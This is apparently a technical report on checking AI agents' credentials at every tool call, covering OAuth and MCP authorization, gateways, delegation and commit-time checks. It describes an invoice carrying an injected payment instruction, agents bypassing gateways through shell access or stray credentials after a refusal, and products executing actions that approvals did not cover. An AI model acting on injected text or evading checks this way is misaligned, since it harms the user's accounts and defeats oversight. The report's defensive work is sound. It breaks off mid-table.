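# Checking AI agents' credentials on every tool call: scope, expiry, revocation and delegation

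## Agents, tools and the credentials they carry

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The agent uses outside systems to edit a file, send an email or pay a bill. Those systems should act only for callers with permission, so the agent presents a credential, which is any data that shows it has permission. In the simplest arrangement, a system checks the credential once, when the agent logs in or starts work, and relies on that result from then on. A system can instead check on every action whether the credential covers that operation, whether it has expired or been revoked, and whether whoever passed it to the agent had the right to do so. These checks run in ordinary software outside the model, so their result does not depend on what the model has read or concluded.

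### How an agent acts

A language model produces text, and a surrounding program, the host, runs a loop that turns the text into action. The host sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a value for each argument. The host runs the call, or forwards it to a service that can, and adds the result to the conversation. Then it sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or the host stops it, and a long job can repeat the loop hundreds of times.

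The model only proposes a payment, and another component makes it. The tool boundary lies between the two, at the point outside the model that a tool call must pass through before it takes effect. The enforcement point is the component that checks the credential there and allows or refuses the call. The model doesn't need to see the credential, because the host's software can attach it to the outgoing request.

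Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host runs the model and keeps the conversation. It creates one client for each outside service, and each client talks to one server, which exposes the tools. By design, a server receives only the context it needs and cannot read the whole conversation. This protects privacy, but it also means that a payments server gets a request and a credential with little evidence of why the agent made the call.

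The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. The release post put downloads of the protocol's main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This version removed sessions. Earlier versions opened with a handshake, and later requests could refer back to it by a session identifier. Now each request carries its own protocol version and client identity, so any copy of the server can answer it. Tool calls also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway in front of the server can allow or refuse a call without reading the message body. Removing sessions suits per-call checking because a server can no longer use a protocol session to carry over an earlier decision, though it can still keep its own record of past decisions.

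An agent can also hand part of a job to a second agent, often called a sub-agent, which has its own conversation and tools. The first agent does this much as it would make any other tool call. The sub-agent then needs some authority to act, which the first agent has to obtain for it.

The rest of this report uses one example. At 09:00, Ana lets an accounting agent pay suppliers A, B and C until 10:00, up to €500 per invoice. The accounting agent delegates to an invoice agent, which may pay supplier B up to €200 until 09:15. The invoice agent pays by calling a payments tool.

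| | Accounting agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Receives its authority from | Ana | the accounting agent |
| May pay | suppliers A, B and C | supplier B |
| Limit | €500 per invoice | €200 |
| Until | 10:00 | 09:15 |

If the invoice agent asks to pay supplier B €180 at 09:10, the enforcement point should let the call through, but it should refuse the same call at 09:16. It should also refuse a €180 payment to supplier A at 09:10, even though Ana had allowed the accounting agent to pay supplier A.

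### OAuth roles and access tokens

OAuth is the usual standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the account's password. The next version, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), is still a draft. It lets an application obtain access either on behalf of a user, who approves it, or on its own behalf.

OAuth separates four roles. The user owns the data or the account. The client is the application that requests access. The authorization server obtains the user's approval and issues an access token, and the resource server accepts the token and carries out the request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* maps the MCP client to the OAuth client and the MCP server to the resource server. In the example, Ana is the user, the accounting agent is a client, the payments tool is the resource server, and Ana's company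 runs an authorization server that neither agent controls.

In MCP, the client first calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses with a 401 status code and points the client to a description of itself that names the authorization server to use. The client opens a browser at the authorization server and specifies which MCP server it wants to reach. Ana approves, the authorization server returns a code, and the client exchanges the code for an access token. From then on, the client must send the token with every HTTP request, and the MCP server must confirm that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it.

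There are two sizeable exceptions. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server may accept requests without a token. A server that runs on the user's machine and communicates with the host over standard input and output should skip this exchange and take its credentials from the environment, meaning settings already present where the program runs.

OAuth itself does not fix what an access token looks like. Bertocci (2021), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardized a format that many vendors had already adopted in their own variants: a short set of named fields with a signature over them. Decoded, the accounting agent's token could contain these fields:

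```
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "payments-tool",
  "client_id": "accounting-agent",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796637600,
  "jti": "7f3a91c2"
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server that made the token. The subject (`sub`) is the user the client acts for, and `client_id` identifies the client, so a payment log can show that the accounting agent paid an invoice on Ana's behalf. The audience (`aud`) is the one service that should accept the token. The scope lists what the token permits. The times of issue (`iat`) and expiry (`exp`) are in seconds since the start of 1970; the two values here are 3,600 seconds apart and represent 09:00 and 10:00. The last field, `jti`, uniquely identifies this token. Bertocci makes every field mandatory except the scope, which should appear if the client asked for one.

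A well-formed token can still be a poor match for the permission behind it. The scope string above covers creating payments but doesn't include the limits of three suppliers and a €500 ceiling. The format also doesn't require a short lifetime. Bertocci's example token expires about 245 days after it is issued. Those dates are only illustrative, but a real token with the same dates would outlast Ana's one-hour permission by eight months.

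Because the token is self-contained and signed, the payments tool can verify it with the authorization server's published key, without contacting that server. Bertocci notes that this is common where different organisations run the tool and the authorization server. The other kind of token is an opaque string with no content that the payments tool can read. The tool has to query the authorization server to determine what the token permits, a step called introspection. This requires a network round trip, but the answer is current. A signed token records what was true when it was issued. If Ana withdraws her permission at 09:05, the token's fields do not change and its signature still verifies.

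Bertocci also forbids the client to inspect its own token, because the authorization server and the resource server may change the format at any time. An agent should therefore learn its limits from its instructions or from refused calls, rather than by reading the token.

Access tokens often come with a refresh token. The client sends the access token to the tool, but it sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token. This lets each access token be short-lived while the job goes on. However, the agent's authority may last past the expiry time in its access token, because an agent with a working refresh token can keep getting new access tokens.

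### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A program that sends a token chooses which authority to use, but much software uses authority without choosing it. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, calls this ambient authority, defined as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". For example, when a Unix program opens a file, it names the file but presents no credential, and the operating system allows or refuses the request according to the permissions of the account the program runs under. An agent that runs inside Ana's account, with her files and saved logins, has ambient authority over everything she can reach.

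Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of what goes wrong. It tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in that directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, and one user gave the billing file's name for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

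Each part had worked as intended. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and no way to keep them apart. He finds the obvious repairs inadequate. Refusing all file names in SYSX could block users with a legitimate reason to write there, and a special rule for the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but they soon found applications that needed more than two.

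Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" which proves that its presenter may access the object named in it. In Hardy's design, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the output file. Each capability identifies a file and authorizes writing to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler, and so cannot trick the compiler into overwriting it.

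An accounting agent with Ana's full bank login is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. A supplier's invoice names the account to be paid, and the agent uses Ana's authority to pay it. A credential that permits only payments to supplier B removes most of the danger, but probably not all of it, because the analogy with the compiler is imperfect in two ways.

Access tokens are easy to copy. Miller and colleagues distinguish strict capabilities, which one program can pass to another only over a connection it already has, from a looser kind that the holder can copy and give to anyone, like a physical key. They put signed certificates in the looser group. An ordinary access token also belongs there because it is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it unless a further signature ties it to a key that only the rightful client has.

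The second difference seems to me the deeper one.

Hardy's compiler had separate lines of code for writing statistics and debugging output, so the purpose of each write was clear, but the compiler had no way to express it. A language model, however, reads Ana's instructions and the supplier's invoice in one stream of text and can mistake one for the other. A narrow credential limits what a confused agent can do but doesn't prevent the confusion.

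### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper also contains the principle behind per-call checking, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It is one of the paper's eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They say it applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

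Saltzer and Schroeder also foresaw that designers would want to gain speed by checking once and remembering the result. They advise scepticism towards such proposals but don't ban them, and they describe all eight principles as warnings more than absolute rules. If a system does remember results, it must update them when authority changes, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the payments tool's software checks the accounting agent at 09:00 and stores the result "allowed". Someone must then make sure that the stored result changes if Ana withdraws her permission, and also at 10:00, when the permission expires on its own.

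Two of the other principles also matter here. Least privilege means that every program should run with only the privileges its job needs. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The argument for refusing by default is that mistakes are easier to notice, because a faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse a legitimate user, who complains. If the system instead relies on rules that block access, a mistake tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice.

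### Why agents strain older practice

Many problems with agents' credentials predate agents, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pointed out in August 2026. *Back to the Future*, its post on agent identity, describes people who share their passwords with agents, and developers who give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who has them and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post recommends treating agents as "first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and each tied to the person or system that operates it. NIST expects existing standards, including OAuth, to provide the foundation.

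Agents make the old problems harder. A conventional program makes only the calls its developers wrote, so an administrator can review them in advance and permit only those. An agent chooses its calls at run time, so nobody can list them beforehand, and administrators are tempted to grant broad access instead. NIST warns that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" towards a goal, and that even a tightly restricted one may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access.

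Agents also read text that strangers wrote, which may contain prompt injection, meaning text that steers the agent towards someone else's goal. Suppose an invoice from supplier B contains a line in tiny print telling the reader to pay supplier C €450 first. If the accounting agent follows this instruction, the payment goes through, because Ana's permission covers supplier C and amounts up to €500. If the invoice agent follows it, the enforcement point refuses the payment, because that agent may pay only supplier B. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) also distinguishes what a model is persuaded to decide from what the surrounding system permits, and argues that a successful injection gains nothing if the system refuses the action regardless of intent.

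A long-running agent can keep working after the user has changed her mind, and a short-lived agent can leave behind a credential that works for months. NIST observes that many organisations deploy short-lived agents without realising that those agents' credentials should be equally short-lived. Some basic design choices remain open. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asks whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

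When the accounting agent delegates to the invoice agent, the request that reaches the payments tool is two steps removed from Ana, who may not know that the invoice agent exists. The enforcement point needs evidence of both grants, and evidence that the second is no wider than the first, a property called attenuation. If the accounting agent took the easy course and passed along its own token, the invoice agent could pay any of the three suppliers up to €500 an invoice until 10:00, and the payments would be logged under the accounting agent's name.

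The agent could ask Ana to approve every payment, but NIST cautions against relying too heavily on such approvals. People who are asked too often learn to click "allow" by reflex, and NIST compares the result to attacks in which a thief floods a user with login prompts until the user accepts one. With forty invoices to get through before 10:00, Ana would probably stop reading the requests well before the last one.

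## What is checked on each call, and where

Ana can't review forty invoices one by one, so the enforcement point has to approve or reject each payment without her. For example, at 09:10 the invoice agent asks the payments tool to pay supplier B €180, which the enforcement point should allow. The request contains the tool's name, the argument values and an access token. The enforcement point runs eight tests before any money moves, and each test stops some call that would pass the other seven.

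### One payment, test by test

1. Signature and issuer. The enforcement point verifies the token's signature with a key that the company's authorization server has published, and compares the issuer field with that server's exact name. If someone had edited the invoice agent's limit from €200 to €400, the signature would no longer match.
2. Audience. The token must name the payments tool. The same authorization server may issue tokens for a test copy of the payments system, with a genuine signature and an identical scope, and those must not move real money.
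3. Time. The token must not have expired, so the same request fails at 09:16.
4. Revocation. If Ana withdrew her permission at 09:08, nothing in the token changed. The enforcement point has to learn of the withdrawal from elsewhere, for instance by introspection.
5. Presenter. A thief who copied the token out of a log file has a genuine, current token. A signature on the request, made with a key that only the invoice agent controls, tells the two apart.
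6. Delegation chain. Suppose an injected instruction led the accounting agent to grant the invoice agent payments to supplier D. The invoice agent's own credential would then cover D, and only a comparison with Ana's original grant exposes the problem.
7. Scope against the actual arguments. A €210 payment to supplier B exceeds the €200 limit. This test needs the values that the tool will use, since the tool's name is the same for every payment.
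8. Remaining uses. If the grant covers one payment, a second copy of the €180 request passes every earlier test. Only a stored count shows that the agent has already used its allowance.

If the call passes, the enforcement point forwards it and writes a log entry with the token's identifier, the arguments, the decision and the result. It should also log refusals, and AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends an alarm for when refusals spike. The log needs protection from later edits. *SchemaCaps*, a 2026 paper on tool updates that widen an agent's authority, describes a proxy that signs each entry and links it to the previous one with a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Altering or truncating this log leaves a detectable break, but the method can't expose an operator who shows different logs to different clients.

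Most of these tests could run in any order, because any failure means rejection. Bertocci, whose rules for signed tokens cover the first three, lists issuer and audience before the signature. Those rules also include a check of the token's declared type, because an authorization server may sign login tokens with the same keys, and a login token identifies Ana without giving anyone permission to spend her money. The test of remaining uses changes stored data, so it belongs at the end, where a call that fails another test can't use up the allowance.

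OAuth itself requires fewer checks than the full list. The OAuth 2.1 draft by Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt requires the server to check expiry, access to the requested resource, scope and any further policy of its own. The server must verify "for every request" that the token was meant for this server and this action, and refuse the request if it wasn't. But revocation is not among the required checks and appears only in the definition of an error code. A payments tool could therefore run every check the draft requires and still accept a token that Ana revoked five minutes earlier. The draft also leaves the delegation chain and the count of uses to extensions or local policy.

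### When evidence is missing

A test can also produce no answer, for example when the revocation service times out, the token has no audience field, or the request contains the invoice agent's grant but not Ana's. The enforcement point must refuse the call in all these cases, because withholding evidence is usually easier than forging it. If it allowed the call, an attacker who can't forge a grant from Ana could get through by leaving it out of the request, and one who can't undo a revocation might be able to get through by flooding the service that reports it.

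*Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed mandates on agents' actions, splits the work between a small interceptor in the path of each call and a separate decision service that consults the mandates, revocation data and usage counters. The interceptor fails closed, meaning that it blocks the call when it can't get a decision. AWS's gateway also refuses calls by default, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. The gateway also has a log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. AWS recommends this mode for trying out new rules on live traffic, but if an operator forgets to switch modes afterwards, the gateway won't block the calls that the rules forbid.

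If the authorization server goes down at 09:05, refusing calls that can't be checked may also stop Ana's legitimate payments. That gives operators a reason to add exceptions, which an attacker can target.

### Where the enforcement point can sit

The same eight tests can run in several places, and each place has different information and a different weakness.

| Place | Information available | How a call escapes the check |
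|---|---|---|
| The tool's own server | the token, the final arguments, the tool's own records | the server's developer left out a test |
| A gateway in front of many tools | the token, the arguments, calls to every tool behind it | the agent reaches the tool by another route |
| A credential broker | what a gateway has, plus the real secrets | the agent has another copy of the secret |
| The agent framework | the proposed call and the whole conversation | a developer forgot to wrap a tool, or an attacker controls the agent's program |

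The tool's own server is in one respect the safest place to check credentials, because every payment has to arrive there. The server can also look up whether the company has already paid an invoice. The drawback is that each tool needs its own correct implementation, often from a different supplier.

A gateway allows every call to be checked in one place. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes an architecture with a gateway between all tool servers and the agents, which run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines. For each call, the gateway sends a policy engine the agent's and user's identities, the tool, the arguments and session details. AWS's rules can likewise combine fields from the token with the arguments and the time of day. For example, a rule can let clinicians reschedule appointments only for patients in their own panel.

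To apply such rules, a gateway has to read the whole request, because the tool's name is in a header but the arguments stay in the body, as an example from Model Context Protocol (2026) shows. A gateway that reads only the headers can block the payments tool altogether but can't tell a payment of €180 from one of €18,000. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a tool removed from the list the agent receives may remain callable, so the check has to be on the execution path.

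The gateway must also translate each call into the terms its rules use, such as "pay, supplier B, €180". *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) examines what can happen when operators apply one policy in several places: a wrapper in the agent's code, an MCP gateway, a proxy for web traffic, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. The code at any of these points may drop an argument, rewrite a host name or change a number, so that the policy engine correctly applies the policy to a call that differs from the one the agent made.

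A credential broker goes further than a gateway by keeping secrets away from the agent. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the agent refers to a secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway inserts the real secret only after authorizing the call.

The agent framework, the library developers use to build an agent, is closest to the model and has the most context, but its protection depends on how carefully the developer uses it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of control functions in agent frameworks, notes that a wrapper covers only the tools routed through it. Automated code analysis finds some of the tools left out, but it misses functions that the program selects at run time and calls inside third-party packages.

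Many agent frameworks don't check each call's argument values against what someone authorized. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but none has a fixed check of argument values by default. An unauthorized payout went through under LangChain's defaults, while the paper's own gate, ScopeGate, refused the identical call. ScopeGate checks scope, authorization, a ceiling on the amount and repeated requests, and refuses any call that no rule allows. None of 48 prepared attempts got past it. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls, though ten are too few to show how often it would obstruct ordinary work.

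### Ways around a gateway

Suppose the accounting agent can also run shell commands and read the file that holds its access token. It can then send a payment request directly to the payments tool's network address, and the gateway's log won't record it. Even an agent that isn't hostile may do this to finish its job after the gateway refuses a request.

For a remote tool, this bypass needs both a network path and a usable credential, so removing either one stops it. In *Mandato*, the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, which proves its identity with a certificate. *aiAuthZ* describes putting the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway and giving it no access to the host machine's files. It ranks the credential broker as stronger, because a call that evades the gateway then has no credential to use.

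Calls to locally run tools are harder to check because the host exchanges messages with these tools over standard input and output (STDIO), so a network gateway never receives the calls. If a local tool's environment contains a payment key, the tool can contact the bank directly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client and recommends running them in a sandbox with minimal access.

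A proxy on the user's machine can also check the calls. The one in *SchemaCaps* sits between the client and a local server, compares the arguments with the tool's approved definition and applies a policy. It added 0.47 milliseconds per call on a two-core machine. Each change to a tool's definition requires one new decision, which took 22 milliseconds at the median and 10.5 seconds at worst. The proxy checks only calls that go through it to that server, so an agent with a shell can bypass it by starting another program.

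*Stop Means Stop* moves the check below the application, where the operating system forces all network traffic from the tool's process through the gate, including traffic from tools the developer forgot to wrap. The guarantee doesn't cover files, shared memory or messages between programs on the same machine. An agent confined this way couldn't reach the bank unchecked, but it might still delete Ana's invoices from the disk.

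### What MCP requires

The MCP authorization specification of 28 July 2026 makes the tool's server responsible for most of the checking. MCP's official authorization page requires the audience check described earlier, and it requires the client to send the token in a header with every HTTP request, never in the web address. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* adds that the server must validate the token before processing the request.

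The server returns status 401 for a missing, invalid or expired token, 403 for a token without the necessary scope, and 400 for a malformed request. After a 401 the agent's host can fetch a new token, but after a 403 a new token with the same scope would fail again. The 403 response should name the scope the call needs so that the client can request wider permission through what the specification calls a step-up flow.

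A server must reject tokens meant for other services, and it must not pass on the token it receives. If the payments tool has to call a bank, it needs a separate token from the bank's authorization server. Forwarding the invoice agent's token would make it unclear in the bank's records who made the request, and could bypass limits that depend on the token's intended recipient. Model Context Protocol also describes a thief relaying a stolen token through a server that breaks these rules.

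Removing sessions created a related risk. A server that has to remember something between calls can give the client a handle, such as a shopping cart number, which the client returns as an ordinary argument. The server must not treat possession of the handle as proof of identity. It should store the data under the user's identity from the verified token, so that a stranger who guesses the number can't access the data.

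Dissanayaka (2026) advises servers in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* to validate the token again on every call instead of caching a decision. This check doesn't renew the user's consent. Dissanayaka also observes that OAuth captures consent once, and that the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured.

The two exceptions mentioned earlier, optional authorization and local STDIO tools, leave large gaps. A server that accepts anonymous calls still conforms, and none of the rules above governs how a local tool uses its credentials. A narrower gap affects payments. A server may work out the required scope from a call's arguments, but no rule requires it to check a €210 payment against a €200 limit.

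### How many deployed servers authenticate callers

Authorization is optional, and some deployed servers omit it. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each an MCP handshake, and 7,973 responded as live servers.

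| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row overstates the harm somewhat, since most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a server that a company had meant for internal use, and it gave any caller access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

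Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown client register itself with the authorization server, affected 96.6% of them. The team had selected only servers that offer this feature, which fewer than half of the OAuth servers did, so the figure can't be generalized to the rest. MCP's current rules deprecate the feature. Registration flaws affect how a client gets its token, so even a perfect check on each call would accept a token that an attacker obtained through one of them.

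A smaller survey, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), confirmed 640 public MCP servers during July 2026, tested 414 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. That figure includes any servers protected by an API key instead, so the share with no authentication may be lower. Zhou and colleagues put the share without OAuth at about 70%. The two studies located their servers in different ways, so the difference between the figures is weak evidence of a trend.

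Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. The set of servers changes quickly, and 41.6% of the 464 servers in the third scan had disappeared by the fourth, three days later. Both studies covered only the public internet, not servers inside company networks. Their percentages don't measure how many of the servers that require a token also compare its scope with the call's arguments.

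### *Delegation Without Trust*

Measurements of deployed servers show how often operators leave out or misconfigure authentication. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ask what common frameworks and standards would fail to cover even if operators used them correctly. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and require that the agent still can't exceed the authority someone delegated to it. They consider four threats:

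- a confused deputy, in which injected text leads an agent to misuse authority that it legitimately has;
- theft of a token and its replay from somewhere else;
- escalation, in which injected text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions beyond its task;
- a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs.

They derive eight requirements from these. The table gives their ratings of what three frameworks and MCP provide by default, and how many of nine identity and delegation standards fully provide each item.

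| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP | Standards with full coverage, of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every grant traceable to a person | no | partial | 3 |
| Delegation only narrows authority | no | no | 2 |
| Credential works only for its rightful holder | no | partial | 3 |
| Short-lived credentials | no | yes | 5 |
| Automatic key rotation | no | partial | 1 |
| Prompt revocation | no | partial | 0 |
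| Complete, tamper-evident log | no | no | 0 |
| Decision made outside the model | no | partial | 3 |

Dantuluri and Sundi rated LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen vulnerable to all four threats. They rated MCP vulnerable to all except token theft, against which it gives partial protection because a token for one server won't work at another. To rate LangGraph, they ran it with a scripted agent in place of a model and observed whether the agent's out-of-scope tool calls executed. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP, they read the specification.

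A scripted agent can fairly test whether a framework blocks a bad call, though it can't show how often a real model would make one. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's independent audit. Dantuluri and Sundi's ratings for MCP are less reliable. Their separate comparison of standards gives MCP no credit for key rotation or revocation and partial credit for logging, which contradicts their ratings of its defaults on all three. Their full score for short-lived credentials also seems too high, since MCP only recommends them.

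Dantuluri and Sundi emphasise that no single standard meets all eight requirements and that nobody has combined the standards for delegation between agents. Their ratings of the nine standards support a stronger conclusion, that combining all nine would still leave revocation and logging only partly covered.

They built a broker in about 160 lines of Python to fill the gap. Each agent has a workload identity, which is a cryptographic identity for a running program. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that is narrower than the old one and works only with the recipient's identity. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, whether it has been revoked, who is presenting it and whether the call is within its limits. The broker does this without consulting the model. Revoking a token also disables the tokens derived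 from it.

The broker was compared with a default runtime, written for the comparison, in which agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides what it may do. All four attacks succeeded against the default runtime, which is unsurprising because its design includes none of the eight requirements. The broker blocked all four. However, it stops a confused deputy only from acting outside its grant, so a hijacked invoice agent could still pay a fake €180 invoice from supplier B.

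The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design. These included removing a limit from a token, widening the scope during delegation, delegating another agent's token and using the child of a revoked token. In one attack, the token contained a limit that the broker couldn't parse, and the broker refused the call, as the rule on missing evidence requires. It also accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. This mainly rules out crude programming errors, because guessing a valid signature is practically impossible in any sound scheme. In a further test, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use a stolen token, as the designers expected, so the presenter test is only as reliable as the system that issues those identities.

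To measure how far an attack could spread, Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. With a shared bearer token, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100. With the broker, it could reach exactly the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5. They acknowledge that the ratio depends on the sizes they chose for the environment and the tasks. The more useful finding is that a confined agent's reach stays the same as a company adds tools, while the reach of an agent with a shared token grows with every addition.

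Dantuluri and Sundi work at VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, connected the broker to any of the frameworks, or tested it with a live model. In real use, it would have to translate tool calls into its simple pairs of tool and resource. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* reports that arguments are lost and numbers altered at this step.

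Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a delegated token took about 5.4, excluding network time. The *SchemaCaps* proxy, which handles real messages between a client and a tool, took roughly 180 times as long per call, but still under half a millisecond. A model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to produce the call.

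## Why a single check at the start is not enough

Even a cheap check is wasted if an earlier result still holds. The argument against one-time gating, which means relying on a single check at the start, has three premises:

1. Authority can change while a task is under way.
2. The effect that a service carries out can differ from the one that somebody approved.
3. The agent may not notice.

An effect is a lasting change outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent email or published code. Either of the first two premises is enough to make a correct check at 09:00 misleading by 09:10. The third rules out the simplest remedy, which is to trust the agent to stop when it no longer has permission. If all three hold, the system must confirm at the commit point that the agent has authority for the exact effect. The commit point is the last moment at which the system can still withhold the effect.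 Withdrawing permission after that doesn't help because, as *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) notes, revocation prevents later use of authority but doesn't undo a completed operation.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this conclusion commit-time authorization and provides most of the evidence for it, including experiments with five models and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

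### Authority that changes during the task

Ana can withdraw her permission at 09:08, but authority can also become outdated or excessive as the work moves on, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls authorization decay. The user may change her instructions, or the agent may finish the task forty minutes before its token expires. A call that was valid at the start of a job may therefore be invalid later.

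The idea that authorization should continue during use is more than twenty years old. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, observed that classic access control makes its decision before granting access, and that access then persists without further checks. Their alternative, usage control, adds tests that run while the access lasts. In simplified form, two of its rules are:

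```
allowed(s, o, r)  ⇒  preA(s, o, r)
stopped(s, o, r)  ⇐  not onA(s, o, r)
```

Here *s* is the user or program, *o* is the object and *r* is the right, such as reading. The first rule allows access only if the test before access, *preA*, passes. The second stops access as soon as the ongoing test, *onA*, fails. Both tests depend on attributes of the user and the object, which can change during use. For example, each reading of an e-book can reduce a prepaid balance. In one of the paper's examples, at most ten people may use an object at once, and when an eleventh arrives, the session that started first ends.

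Park and Sandhu also gave the example of checking for revocation throughout an access, and remarked that systems rarely did this. Their model suits long sessions best. A payment ends almost at once, with no session to interrupt, so an agent's authority needs to be checked at each payment.

MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) failure as one in which a program checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between and invalidate the result. In the entry's example, a program runs with an administrator's privileges on behalf of ordinary users. It calls `access()` to check whether the user may write to a file, then `fopen()` to open it. Both calls take a file name, so if an attacker replaces the file with a link to another one between the two calls, the program opens a file that the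 user had no right to change.

Only a few lines of code separate the two calls in MITRE's example, but an agent may read documents, plan and delegate for an hour between an approval and the action that depends on it. Even a short interval can matter. Rashidi describes a flaw in early versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project.

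An agent's own actions can end its authority. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval covered a support ticket only while it was at version 7. All five models sent two approved changes to the ticket in a single message. The first change created version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. LangChain applied the second change anyway in all five runs.

### Approvals that did not cover the effect

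The second premise is that what an agent does can differ from what was authorized, even at the start. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, which are vendors' notices of flaws they have fixed, for the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In every case, the product did something that a person's approval or an operator's policy did not cover. The table shows five of these cases.

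| Approved | Carried out | Did something change in between? |
|---|---|---|
| a command that runs a script | the script, after someone had rewritten it | yes |
| an action waiting in a queue | that action, after the operator had tightened the policy | yes |
| a command as displayed | the command with arguments that the display had left out | no |
| a plugin at one fixed version | code from a branch with the same name | no |
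| a run on one machine | the run on a different machine | no |

In 12 of the 17 cases, the approval never covered the action's effect. In the other five, something changed after the approval. The vendors classified four of those five as time-of-check to time-of-use failures, but none of the 12. Repeating the check just before the action would not have helped in the 12, because the same faulty comparison would have given the same wrong answer. In seven of the 17 cases, the vendor's fix was to record more of the action in the approval or show more of it to the person approving.

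Santos-Grueiro set his selection rules before reading the advisories and excluded four that were open to dispute. The cases show that both kinds of failure occurred in products people were using. However, 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and a collection of known failures can't show how often approvals fail.

The design of agent frameworks makes more such failures likely. LangChain's approval feature matches a person's decisions to the waiting calls by list position. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, executes every pending action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval policy or the outside state when the tool runs. OpenAI's agent kit does somewhat better because it looks up a decision tied to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.

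### The five parts of a complete justification

Checking at the right moment does little good unless we define what must be true at that moment. Santos-Grueiro requires a five-part justification. The last column applies the parts to the invoice agent's €180 payment, with some details added.

| Part | What must hold at the commit point | In the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (*g*) | a permission is still in force and names this exact effect | nobody has withdrawn the permission to pay this invoice |
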